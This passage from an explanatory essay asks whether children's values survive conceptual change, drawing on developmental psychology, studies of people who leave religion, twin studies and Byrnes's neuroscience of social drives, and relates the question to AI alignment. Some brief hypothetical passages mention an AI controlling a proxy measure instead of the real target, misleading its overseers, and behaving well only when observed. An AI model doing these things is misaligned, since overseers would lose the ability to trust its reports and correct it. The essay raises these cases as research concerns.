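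Children can therefore be attached to a being they have never believed in. This removes one reason for thinking that a child's fondness for Santa must end when her belief does, since she could go on loving him as a character in a story, but it doesn't show that she will. A child with an imaginary companion never has to adjust to finding out that it isn't real, and most companions disappear during childhood anyway. A feeling that began as pretence may also differ from one that began as belief. A girl who thinks Santa is real may trust him to come on Christmas Eve, and she can hardly keep that trust once she learns that he won't.

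### People who leave their religion

The nearest adult comparison is loss of religious faith, the LessWrong entry's example of an ontological crisis. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues have found that people who leave a religion often keep some of the outlook that went with it, which they call religious residue.

*Religious residue* (2021) compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people. Young (2020) describes its three studies in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past*. The first surveyed just over 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Religious people rated themselves as the most helpful to others, followed by formerly religious people and then never religious people.

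The second study, of 1,626 people in the same places, measured behaviour. Participants could donate part of their payment to Save the Children, and the formerly religious gave less than the religious but more than the never religious. Participants could also volunteer for a short extra survey. Among those who agreed, religious people offered more time than either of the other groups. The third study used annual surveys of New Zealanders from 2009 to 2017. In any given year, people were much more likely to leave religion and keep volunteering than to give up both.

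Young points out that participants in the first two studies had to state their religious identity first, which may have prompted current and former believers to act as a religious person should. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because the participants also answered many other questions.

*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) found a similar pattern in how strongly people endorsed five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, by some of the same researchers, reports that former believers valued fairness about as much as current believers did. It also describes a study that followed young Americans for 10 to 11 years, from adolescence into their twenties. Those who had left religion fell between the still religious and the never religious in how much they valued security, conformity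 and tradition. They did not differ significantly from the never religious in benevolence, the value closest to caring about other people.

Some values changed in the opposite direction. Gayman (2021), in *'Residue effect'*, reports that the young people who had left religion valued self-direction, pleasure and achievement more than those who had never been religious. Political views show no residue either. In *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), which pooled six samples totalling 7,089 adults, former believers were more liberal than both believers and people who had never been religious. The idea that people keep a fixed share of their former outlook cannot explain these results.

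An average for former believers that falls between those of the other two groups can also mislead. Suppose believers average 8 on a test of respect for tradition and people who were never religious average 4. If former believers average 6, each may have lost half the difference, or half of them may have lost all of it and the rest none. Former believers may also have been less devout than others before they left, in which case their scores were already in the middle.

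Even when former believers keep a value, habit may explain it better than persistence. Someone who used to volunteer through a church may carry on because they know the other volunteers and have always kept Saturdays free. Young suggests that being a volunteer can become part of a person's identity whether or not they are religious. The residue also seems to fade, since the longer people have been out of religion, the more their morals and values resemble those of people who were never in it. We would expect habits to fade this way when nobody reinforces them, though a sincerely held value might also weaken among friends who don't share it.

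The surrounding culture is a less likely explanation for why former believers differ from people who have never been religious, because both groups live in the same culture. Macquarie University's *New research shows religion lingers among nonbelievers in largely secular societies* describes a 2025 study in which even atheists in secular countries showed an intuitive preference for religious belief, but this does not explain the difference between the two groups.

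People can leave a religion without ceasing to believe in God. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *To Hell With the Devil*, found that some people who had left still held beliefs such as those about hell and the devil, so leaving had not fully changed their ontology. Others may have had little faith to lose. In a survey of 1,304 Americans for a conference poster, *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), only 20% of the former believers said they had once been deeply committed. The survey found no religious residue in cooperative moral values, but religious and never-religious people did not differ on these values either, so there was no religious difference in these values for former believers to retain.

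The residue studies also mostly measure values that make sense without God, such as respect for tradition and giving to charity. Devotion to God is the value most comparable to a child's love of Santa, so a good test would follow deeply committed believers who later become convinced that there is no God.

### Whether only the beliefs change

In 2022, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that many human values will not fit into much more sophisticated ontologies. In his view, people's values grow out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, and these rules use messy concepts. Someone who disapproves of betting may learn that every action with an uncertain result is a kind of bet. "Don't bet" then seems to rule out even getting out of bed, so the rule becomes hard to endorse. Ngo thinks faith in God is similarly hard to endorse for someone who no longer believes that God exists.

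Ngo's companion essay, *Science-informed normativity*, explains why. Most people would think it irrational to say that souls are not a meaningful concept while claiming to value people's souls. A person who gives up the concept is under pressure to restate the value in other terms, and there may be several reasonable ways to do it. Two people who begin with almost the same value could therefore end up with very different ones.

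Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that changes in ontology do not harm real values. People did not stop valuing one another when they began to see humans as collections of atoms instead of immortal souls. Ruthenis compares a former believer to a boy who comes home expecting the cake his mother promised to bake and finds that she was too busy to make it. He has learned something disappointing about the world, but he likes cake as much as before. Someone who stops believing in God likewise finds that the world contains less of what they value. They may turn to other things they care about, or discover that they had really wanted something that came with faith, such as a sense of purpose.

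One critic answered that the cake is a poor comparison, because cake would be good whether or not there is one in the kitchen, but for many believers God is what makes other things good. If God does not exist, the things they valued for God's sake lose their value too. Ruthenis replied that someone who values things only because God commands them values them as a means, and that their underlying values need not change. Still, it seems that many believers would describe themselves as the critic does, and Ruthenis can accommodate this only by looking for a deeper value behind the one they report.

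That makes Ruthenis's view difficult to test. Ruthenis suggests that values might be defined as whatever is robust to changes in ontology. On that definition no value could be lost, because anything that disappeared would not count as a value. Armstrong's warning about naming the true values afterwards applies fully to this definition.

The view makes a prediction if we specify in advance what the child valued. A girl who loved Santa for his own sake, and has since stopped believing in him, should still be delighted if he turned out to exist. If she would be indifferent, she has lost her affection along with her belief. If she would be pleased because she might get more presents, she probably valued the presents. An interviewer could ask about this in about a minute, but nobody seems to have done so.

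Another critic argued that a former believer is the same person but a different agent. A committed believer cannot imagine living without God, and would not accept that the later unbeliever carries on their aims. Ruthenis suspects that religions encourage this attitude because it helps them keep their members. But rejecting a later self does not settle whether the person's values have changed. Many teenagers would be appalled by their future selves, and some would misjudge how much those selves had given up.

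A third reply argued in the opposite direction, that a god can keep its central place in someone's thinking after they accept that it does not physically exist, because people can deal with a god in imagination, whereas they cannot eat an imaginary cake. Imaginary companions show that children can deal with a being in this way. But as another participant pointed out, many people who become convinced that their religion is mistaken stop worshipping.

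### Wei Dai's unresolved crisis

Ruthenis's example of people and atoms assumes that humans have already moved their values into a new ontology. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI alignment, had argued in 2012 that they have not. Dai imagines a robot built to find loose change around a house, with a goal that refers to everyday objects such as coins. When a prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, the goal no longer applies to anything, and the robot crashes.

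People know about particle physics and can still act on their values. Dai's explanation is that they never replace their everyday model. They go on treating the self, other people and lifeless matter as basic kinds of thing, and use physics only when it helps with a particular problem. Someone who wants to spare a friend pain never has to work out which movements of particles count as pain. On this account, people avoid the crisis without resolving it. Shtulman and Valcarcel's students, who hesitated over statements on which their old and new theories conflicted, may have been doing something similar.

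Dai doubts that the arrangement could last if people could copy or merge their minds. An egoist with a thousand copies would have to decide which ones to be selfish about, and the everyday idea of a self doesn't determine which. Dai also thinks there may be no principled translation, in which case it would be reasonable to feel some loss of meaning.

Dai considers loss of faith at most a mild crisis, because a world of gods, people and matter is much like a world of people and matter, while a world of particles contains none of them as basic things. One commenter disagreed, arguing that loss of faith is harder because the old value has nothing left to refer to if God or Santa is not real. If pain is real but not fundamental, the value still refers to something in the world, however complicated the description.

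Another commenter doubted that people need an explicit translation. The world produces a person's everyday picture of it through the senses and the brain, and the person values things in that picture. These two steps connect the person's values to the physical world, even if nobody can write the connection down. This works well for a friend's pain, which everyone recognises without physics, but it helps less with a fetus or an insect, because people disagree about whether these feel pain.

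## Adult teaching and correction as the reason values last

Children's values may seem to last because adults, who already have the concepts that the child is moving towards, keep restating the old values in the new terms. A child who wonders whether a beetle can feel pain, for example, has usually already heard an adult say something like "Don't pull its legs off, that hurts." Parents and teachers make many such remarks while a child's concepts are changing, so any loss of concern could be too brief for anyone to notice.

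If values last because adults teach and correct children, then children mostly relearn their values, and the third premise of the argument from childhood is false. But an adult who tells a girl only that trees are alive has taught her a fact about biology without teaching her what to care about. If she then starts to protect trees, her old concern for living things has persisted.

### How adults pass on values

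The psychologist Martin Hoffman thinks a kind of discipline he calls induction is especially important. In induction, a parent explains how the child has affected someone else, for example, "Ben is crying because you knocked over his tower." This draws the child's attention to Ben when she might otherwise think only about getting into trouble. It can also introduce new concepts. A parent who adds that Ben thought his tower would still be there after lunch is teaching her about both beliefs and kindness.

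Research on infants gives more support to insistence than to explanation. *Helping Infants to Help* (Vreden, Köster and colleagues, 2026) studied 273 infants and their mothers in a Ugandan farming community, a Ugandan city and the north of England. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother had a few minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box. The researchers rated how insistent she was and how much she asked, pleaded and explained. In separate tests at 16 and 22 months, the infants had the chance to hand back cups or a bottle that an experimenter had dropped and was reaching for.

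Infants with more insistent mothers helped more, both when their mothers asked and when the experimenter dropped something. With each extra point on the four-point insistence scale, the odds of helping the experimenter were about 1.5 times as high. Explaining and pleading made no detectable difference in the British sample, the only one in which enough mothers did so to allow a test.

This doesn't refute Hoffman. Infants may understand a firm tone better than a reason, and a mother explaining why a cup belongs in a box is not describing anyone's distress. Insistence may also teach a child that people expect her to help, but not make her care about them. The British infants also helped the most when their mothers asked, even though British mothers were the least insistent, so insistence can't explain the differences between the three places.

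Children also learn by watching. The Society for Research in Child Development describes two experiments with 91 German infants aged 16 months, some of whom repeatedly saw an adult help someone who couldn't reach an object. Joscha Kärtner, the senior researcher, concluded that seeing others help affects whether infants help. A child could pick up adult norms this way without anyone explaining them, but a child can also copy an action without caring about the person who benefits.

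Children depend on testimony, meaning what other people tell them, to learn about things they can't see. The psychologist Paul Harris has studied how they learn this way about things like germs and God. Testimony can also extend a value to victims a child can't see. For example, a child who has never visited a farm can only learn from others how farmers treat hens.

### Helping without encouragement

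Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), found that rewarding children for helping made them less likely to help later. This is the opposite of what we might expect if adults produce children's kindness. The study included 36 German children who had each helped an experimenter five times. Each time, the experimenter gave 12 of them a cube to use in a jingling toy, praised another 12, and carried on with her work when the rest helped. All the children then had nine more chances to help without any reward, but they had to leave an attractive toy to do so.

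Children who had received neither praise nor cubes now helped in 89% of the trials, compared with 81% after praise and 53% after cubes. The groups were small, but Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found a similar effect in 96 older children. Those rewarded for sharing equally were later less willing to give things up. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. A common explanation is that children come to see the activity as a way to get rewards, in which case the reward has started to replace their original motive with another.

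Encouragement doesn't seem to matter much in the short term either. In Warneken and Tomasello's *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (2013), two-year-olds could help an experimenter while a parent urged them to, watched silently or waited outside. They helped about equally often in all three situations. In a second experiment, orders or encouragement from an adult made no difference.

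These results show that toddlers don't need an adult's prompting or reward each time they help. But the two-year-olds had already had two years of family life, so we can't conclude that children would have become helpful without adults. *Better Language — Faster Helper* cites research in which one-year-olds whose parents encouraged them more often were later more inclined to help their parents. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) describes infants as naturally altruistic but argues that socialisation becomes important as they grow older and face a wider range of situations.

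The youngest helpers' motives are also unclear. Dahl and Paulus (2019), in *From Interest to Obligation*, propose that infants first help because they enjoy interacting with people, and then because they like to see actions completed. They suggest that children begin to care about others' well-being late in the second year, and start to think that people ought to help at preschool age. In one experiment they cite, 18-month-olds were no more likely to help an experimenter who looked sad than one who didn't. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that infants help much less if they haven't first played at handing objects back and forth with the experimenter.

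On this account, a girl who hands over a dropped pen at one and again at six may do so for different reasons, so her early helping is poor evidence that a value lasted. But children shift from enjoying company to caring about well-being before most of them understand false beliefs, so researchers can still test whether that concern survives later conceptual changes. Dahl and Paulus admit that little is known about how children come to see helping as an obligation. One proposal they discuss is that children work it out from their own experience of helping and being hurt. If so, adults might have less to teach than the relearning hypothesis assumes.

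### Parents and children influence each other

A link between parents' behaviour and children's kindness may also reflect the child's influence on the parent. Warneken and Tomasello describe a 1992 study in which toddlers whose parents more often rewarded or praised them for helping on request were less kind to their peers two years later. Perhaps the praise weakened the children's own motives, or perhaps parents of less helpful toddlers had to work harder to get any help. Another study found a similar tendency in four-year-olds.

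The links can also be quite weak. *Narcissism Moderates the Association Between Autonomy-Supportive Parenting and Adolescents’ Prosocial Behavior* combined four studies of parenting that supports adolescents' independence. The correlation between this kind of parenting and kindness to others was only 0.19 among adolescents who scored high in narcissism, and weaker among the rest. These correlations can't show whether the parenting or the kindness came first, and studies that follow families over time are scarce in some areas. Of the 43 studies of foster families that *Foster Parents’ Parenting and the Social-Emotional Development and Adaptive Functioning of Children* reviewed, only nine were longitudinal.

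Teaching could still be important even if it correlates only weakly with kindness. Correlations depend on differences between families, and nearly all parents tell their children not to hurt people. If that teaching were essential and every child received enough of it, kindness would hardly vary with the amount. To find out what teaching contributes, researchers need to study children who received far less of it than usual.

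### Children who grew up in institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, it began in 2001 with 136 children, 22 months old on average, from six Romanian institutions. The researchers drew names from a hat to choose which children went to foster families the team had trained. The other children stayed in the institutions, but the researchers didn't prevent them from moving to families later. Because the assignment was random, inherited differences can't easily explain differences between the groups.

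*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports on callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of concern for others' feelings, at age 12. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but children in the group that had stayed in institutions were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for high levels of these traits. Foster care benefited boys more than girls. How caregivers had responded to boys' distress at three and a half partly explained the benefit in boys, but caregivers' warmth did not.

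The averages suggest that most children did not need a foster family to develop ordinary concern for others. The cut-off result suggests that severe deprivation did lasting damage to some children. Such a result can depend on a few children near the cut-off, so the exact figure may be unreliable. The trial probably also underestimates the effect of staying in an institution. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that many children in the comparison group had left institutions by about age 12. Across both groups, children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions.

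Even a large benefit would not show that adults restate values after each conceptual change. The children joined their foster families before the age of three, well before most children understand false beliefs or build a biological theory of life. Foster families gave them comfort and individual attention as well as moral teaching. The finding about distress fits the idea that children learn to care by receiving care, but it also fits regeneration, since good care may let innate responses to other people develop normally. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that foster care also reduced irritability at 16, so its effects extended beyond moral values.

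Direct lessons had less success in a small trial described in the review of alternative care. Adolescents in foster care took a six-week course in compassion, with exercises in mindfulness and accepting others. Afterwards, they described themselves as no less callous than those still waiting to take the course. But six weeks is short, and the hypothesis concerns years of everyday correction.

### Learning about beliefs without a shared language

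Deaf children provide a more specific test because many have loving families but little access to language. Most have hearing parents who don't sign fluently. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, describe research by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal, who gave three false-belief tasks to children with different experiences of language:

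| Children | Average age | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf, learned to sign late | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, with a signer at home | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Moderately to severely deaf, used speech | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than hearing children half their age, although the three deaf groups had similar nonverbal IQ and current language skills. Deafness itself was therefore not the cause. Peterson and Siegal suggest that children with a fluent signer at home can talk about things nobody can see, including thoughts. Conversation at school may matter too. In Estonia, children who had signed from birth did better on tests of understanding minds at schools that taught in both sign language and speech than at schools that relied on speech and lipreading.

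In Nicaragua, deaf children who came together at a school from the late 1970s created a new sign language. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied adults who had learned its early form as children. They used a picture story that needed few words and, according to Scientific American, worked much like the one about Maxi. The early signers used few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false belief. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also came to understand false beliefs better.

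In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf Nicaraguans in their twenties and thirties who had no shared language and communicated with gestures they had invented. They could work out what another person saw and how it looked from that person's position, and could remember that a photograph showed something that had since changed. But they failed the false-belief tasks, despite having watched people all their lives. Hearing people with almost no schooling did better, which suggests that education alone doesn't explain the gap.

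The groups were tiny, and the early signers had some understanding of other points of view. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* found that they told stories from several characters' perspectives as easily as younger signers did. Still, the evidence suggests that most people need conversation to acquire the concept of false belief. This makes relearning harder to rule out, because a child whose concept is changing is usually talking with people who can tell her what to value.

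None of these studies measured concern for others before and after the change. But Gagne and Coppola report that people without a shared language show no signs of social impairment and readily engage with family and strangers. If they also comfort people in distress, then, as insulation predicts, that part of their concern doesn't depend on the concept of false belief. Researchers could check this with the hurt finger and empty lunch box tests suggested earlier.

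### Children who reject their parents' practice

Some children adopt values that their parents don't practise. Hussar and Harris, in *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, interviewed 16 children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians in families that ate meat. All 16 said they avoided meat because animals die or suffer. Only 7 of 16 vegetarian children from vegetarian families gave this reason. None of the 16 children who ate meat gave it when explaining why they avoided a particular kind of meat.

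The independent vegetarians considered it fine for other people to eat meat, unless those people had made a commitment not to, so they weren't simply repeating a rule that eating meat is wrong. In a further experiment, 17 independent vegetarians judged it "very bad" to eat meat themselves. Their parents had evidently not sustained this value by example. Adult influence can also weaken a value, as the later decline in concern for animals may illustrate.

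Teaching still played some part in this case, though. The children told the researchers that they had never seen how people raise and slaughter animals, but had heard about it from others, particularly other children. If their friends told them only what happens to animals, the children's existing concern may have led them to give up meat, which would be a good example of persistence or insulation. If their friends also told them that eating animals was cruel, they may have learned part of the value too. Hussar and Harris didn't record those conversations. They also found the vegetarian families through personal contacts, so we can't tell from the study how many children would give up meat after hearing the same news.

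### When the learner overtakes the teacher

If adult correction keeps children's values in place, designers of AI systems can't simply copy it. Adults have already gone through the conceptual changes that children are making. A mother whose son thinks worms have no babies knows what he will probably think in a few years, and can tell him to be gentle with small worms in words that will still make sense then. People who oversee an AI system have the same advantage while it learns what they already know. But if it forms concepts they lack, they can't restate its goals in those concepts.

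A teacher who lacks the later concept may make things worse. A teacher with a single concept of heaviness would mark some correct answers about density wrong. A four-year-old teaching an eight-year-old about right and wrong might insist on punishing the boy who broke fifteen cups by accident. The older child might give up a better judgement, or keep it and learn not to mention it.

One reply is that AI training also involves continued correction. Overseers can rate what a system does and train it again without understanding how it represents the world. Parents often correct children in much the same way. Carey's four-year-old and his mother meant different things by "baby", but she could still have stopped him from hurting a small worm. In de Blanc's example, people who knew only classical physics could keep checking the temperature with a thermometer after the agent had switched to a quantum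 model.

This works as long as the overseers can recognise a bad result. De Blanc's worry about proxies applies if the agent learns to control the thermometer instead of the temperature. Overseers also can't choose between two plans that differ only in ways they have no concepts for. So it matters a lot how much of what people value shows up in results overseers can judge. Anyone can see that a crying child needs help, but someone a system has misled may look content.

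Overseers might also learn an AI system's new concepts from the system itself, then restate their goals in those terms. The older Nicaraguan signers learned to talk about mental states partly from younger, more fluent signers, according to The Transmitter. The younger signers had apparently gone beyond the people they first learned the language from, which shows that learners can reach a concept their teachers lack. But overseers would have to trust the explanations of the system whose values they were trying to check.

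Alison Gopnik's proposal depends less on teachers knowing where the learner should end up. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that people have always faced the alignment problem with their children. Every generation grows up in a somewhat different world, so caregivers pass on their values but also give children a safe place to explore and invent new ones. Gopnik thinks AI researchers could learn from how caregivers balance guidance and independence. She doubts that making machines serve human goals would be enough, because people's goals often conflict and people don't always know what they want.

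Gopnik's model doesn't aim to preserve values exactly. She expects children to change some of their parents' values and reject others, and says the results have by and large served the human community, "at least, so far". A parent may be glad when a daughter rejects an old prejudice. A designer could also welcome an AI system rejecting a prejudice, but would not want it to reject concern for human welfare. Caregiving doesn't guarantee which values a learner will keep.

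Caregivers also usually know more and have more power than those they care for, as in Gopnik's examples of a father with a helpless infant and a teacher with a struggling student. If a system became more capable than its overseers, people would depend on its goodwill. They could still bring it up carefully before then, as parents do. But once they could no longer correct it, the values they had taught it would have to survive further conceptual changes without their help.

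## Innate drives as the source of stable values

Innate drives could keep a child's values in place even if no adult corrected her. If comforting a friend feels good for reasons that don't depend on her ideas about minds or bodies, she will have a motive for kindness whatever she comes to believe. Her drives would regenerate the value each time her concepts changed, so the third premise of the argument from childhood would still be false. But designers of AI systems would have a mechanism to copy that doesn't require teachers who know more than the learner.

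Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed this idea in detail. He wants to know how the brain produces kindness because someone may one day build an AI system that learns the way the brain does.

### A system that learns and a system that steers

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and builds everything a person knows. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genes specify. It supplies the learning system with rewards, for example by making food pleasant to a hungry child and injury unpleasant.

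*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), also by Byrnes, distinguishes two kinds of learning. The first updates a person's understanding of the world but not their desires, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The second uses reward to update desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Conceptual change is the first kind of learning, and the second kind then adjusts how much the child values her new concepts.

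The steering system can't use those concepts to trigger rewards, because genes can't specify in advance which cells in the cortex will come to represent a friend or an insult. Instead, it has crude senses of its own. A circuit for detecting spiders, for example, responds to skittering movement, so it also reacts to a centipede and may miss a spider that sits still. Since the circuit doesn't use the child's concept of a spider, it works the same way before and after she learns any biology.

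This makes the drives stable but raises the problem of how a circuit that recognises only faces, voices and other simple cues can make a girl care about a friend who has moved to another city. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

### A detector for other people

Byrnes's solution is a detector that starts with simple cues and learns to respond to thoughts. Suppose a girl called Mia is playing with her friend Zoe:

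1. Circuits in Mia's brainstem respond to Zoe's face and voice. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of the same species.
2. Part of Mia's learning system tries to predict this signal from whatever she is thinking. When the prediction is wrong, its connections change so that similar thoughts will lead to a better prediction next time.
3. With practice, the prediction becomes able to switch on the signal by itself. Mia now has the same reaction when she reads a letter from Zoe.
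4. When nobody is there, the detector goes on responding to Mia's thoughts but stops learning.

The last step keeps Mia's concern for absent friends from fading. If the detector learned all the time, every thought of Zoe without a face in view would count as a false alarm, and Mia would gradually stop reacting to such thoughts.

The signal also turns Mia's attention away from her own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second, so any feeling her brain represents at that moment is probably what she takes Zoe to be feeling. The steering system has no concept of Zoe, but it can use this information because it has built-in states for pleasure and pain. Mia finds Zoe's pleasure rewarding if she regards Zoe as a friend and Zoe's displeasure rewarding if she regards her as an enemy, so the same circuit would regenerate spite as reliably as compassion.

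*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another of Byrnes's essays, describes a simpler detector that could explain imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the gosling's detector learns what its mother looks like, and then it never learns again. A gosling that sees a boot then may follow the boot, and the attachment lasts because nothing the gosling later learns about the boot can update the detector.

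Byrnes illustrates the human version with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers to buy your spouse a small bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Byrnes is sure he would refuse, although he has never met the aliens and they may not have faces. He explains that the thought of their suffering is unpleasant because the detector has learned to respond to the idea of someone in pain.

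A reader replied that at least 1 to 5% of people would probably keep pressing the button as the deals got worse. Another pointed out that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. Byrnes answered that he uses human kindness only as an existence proof and makes no claim about how common it is. He thought indifference needs no special explanation, since people are indifferent to countless things, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves.

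### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks the circuit behind compassion also makes people want approval. Mia reacts most strongly to Zoe when Zoe looks at her or speaks to her, and at those moments Zoe is usually thinking about Mia. Mia therefore learns to want Zoe to feel good about her in particular. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). The reward also comes when Mia only imagines what Zoe would think, so she can feel proud of keeping a promise nobody else knows about.

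Most rewards don't have this effect. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rules, which would give it no reason to follow them when unobserved. Approval Reward instead responds to a person's own thoughts, so a plan to cheat can feel bad before anyone else could know about it.

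Approval Reward doesn't favour any particular value. It gives Mia a motive to adopt the values of the people she admires, so it makes relearning easier while she admires her parents. When she starts to admire someone else, it could lead her to replace her values. For example, teenagers might care less about animals because the people they look up to care less about them.

According to Byrnes, this is also why people are often happy for their values to change as they grow older. An AI that wanted only to cure cancer would try to keep that goal until it had found the cure. People mostly want to have whatever desires their friends and idols would admire, and those desires may be different in ten years.

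This account is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. If a girl keeps her parents' values, it can be explained by her admiration for them, and if she becomes a vegetarian in a family that eats meat, by her admiration for someone else. To test the account, researchers would need to ask children, before their values change, whom they admire.

### What neuroscientists have established

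Solid evidence supports some of Byrnes's picture. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review atlases of the whole mouse brain that classify cells by the genes they use. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of nerve cells, although the cortex and cerebellum contain more cells. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these deep cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea and the experience of social isolation. Stimulating similar regions in human patients has reportedly produced despair, shame and extreme generosity, but only in individual cases.

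Chen and Macosko explain the variety by the same division between learning and steering. They suggest that each innate drive or reflex needs its own specialised circuit, whereas the learning regions can grow by repeating the same few parts. The atlases fit this proposal but don't prove it, and in particular they don't show that the cortex starts without any concepts. Core cognition, as Carey describes it, includes innate representations of objects and agents, and Byrnes acknowledges that one could avoid the symbol grounding problem by denying that people learn all their concepts from scratch.

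The parts of the account that matter most for values are also the least certain:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Deep brain regions contain specialised circuits, some of which produce specific drives | Established, mainly in rodents |
| Animals react innately to members of their own species | Well supported by their behaviour, such as mating and parenting |
| The cortex learns all its concepts from scratch | Disputed, though Byrnes is confident of it |
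| The detector of other people stops learning when nobody is present | Hypothesis that Byrnes considers promising |
| One circuit produces compassion, spite and the wish for approval | Speculation that Byrnes calls oversimplified at best |

Nobody has found the "thinking of a conspecific" signal in the brain. Byrnes guesses that it comes from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which cells it connects to, and studying those cells one group at a time.

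### A concept that splits in two

A simple calculation shows how reward could keep a value in place when a concept changes. Suppose a young child has a single concept for everything that moves by itself, and values such things at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. She then splits the concept into "animal" and "moving toy", and both new concepts inherit the value of 1. Each time she meets an animal or a toy, its value changes according to the rule

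w ← w + α(r − w)

Here w is the current value, r is the reward from the steering system, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each encounter moves the value towards the reward. In this example, α is 0.2, animals bring a reward of 1, and toys bring a reward of 0.

After one encounter, the value of the toy is 1 + 0.2 × (0 − 1) = 0.8. After two it is 0.64, and after ten it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The value of animals stays at 1 because it already matches the reward. In general, if a concept starts with the value w₀, its value after n encounters is

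r + (w₀ − r)(1 − α)ⁿ

It may look as if the child's concern for animals has persisted. But suppose she had lost it completely when the concept split, so that animals started at 0:

| Concept | Start | After 1 encounter | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, value inherited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal, value lost | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Moving toy, value inherited | 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

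The child ends up caring about animals either way, and after 20 encounters only about 1% of the original difference remains. What she ends up valuing depends almost entirely on the reward, so the old value is regenerated rather than preserved.

Now suppose that reward is switched off, so updates stop. Both concepts stay at 1. The old value has carried over, but the child cares as much about a wind-up mouse as about a real one, because nothing in the old value favours one over the other. A concept that started at 0 would stay at 0. If learning instead continues but the reward is always 0, the value of animals also falls to 0.11 after ten encounters.

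In a real child, the rewards would depend on the steering system's crude senses. A toy with big eyes and a realistic cry might be rewarding, while a worm might not be. The child's concern would then follow faces and cries more closely than her new concept of an animal. This would fit the finding that older children and adults rank worms and butterflies lower than the youngest children do, though people could also learn from others to care less about these animals.

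Regeneration and insulation can work together here. The child's innate response to a face is insulated from changes in her concepts. But when her concept "animal" changes, the reward has to restore the value she attaches to it, which guides decisions such as whether to buy a fur coat.

### What twin studies show about kindness

Twin studies provide evidence that kindness is partly innate, though not evidence of any particular drive. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in kindness than fraternal twins, genes probably explain some of the differences in kindness between children.

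Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, analysed parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour in 9,424 pairs of twins at ages two, three, four and seven. They estimated how much of the variation came from genes and how much from the environment that twins in a family share. The remainder covers experiences that only one twin has and errors in the ratings.

| Source of differences in kindness | Age 2 | Age 7 |
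|---|---|---|
| Genes | 32% | 61% |
| Environment that twins share | 47% | 3% |
| Remainder | 21% | 36% |

Teachers' ratings at age seven gave similar results. In *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a smaller study of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine, Hur and Rushton (2007) attributed 55% of the variation to genes and the rest to experiences that twins don't share.

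The fall in the influence of the shared environment is some evidence against the idea that children's values last because parents keep teaching them. If some families taught kindness much more effectively than others, twins brought up together should be alike at seven whether or not they are identical. But these figures, like the correlations with parenting, measure differences between children, so they can't show the effect of a lesson that nearly every family teaches or a drive that every child has to the same degree. For the same reason, a figure of 61% doesn't mean that 61% of a child's kindness is innate.

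Knafo and Plomin found that genes contributed to both continuity and change in children's kindness, while experiences that twins don't share contributed mainly to change. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* summarises the study as showing that genes produce continuity and the environment produces change, which omits the finding that genes also contribute to change.

Parents may expect identical twins to behave alike, which could bias their ratings. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* cites estimates of 60 to 69% from parents' reports on seven-year-olds, but also an experiment with children aged seven to nine that found no significant genetic influence on how they behaved in a task. A single task is a noisy measure and could easily miss a real influence. Still, the evidence would be stronger if it depended less on parents' and teachers' reports.

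### Children with little concern for others

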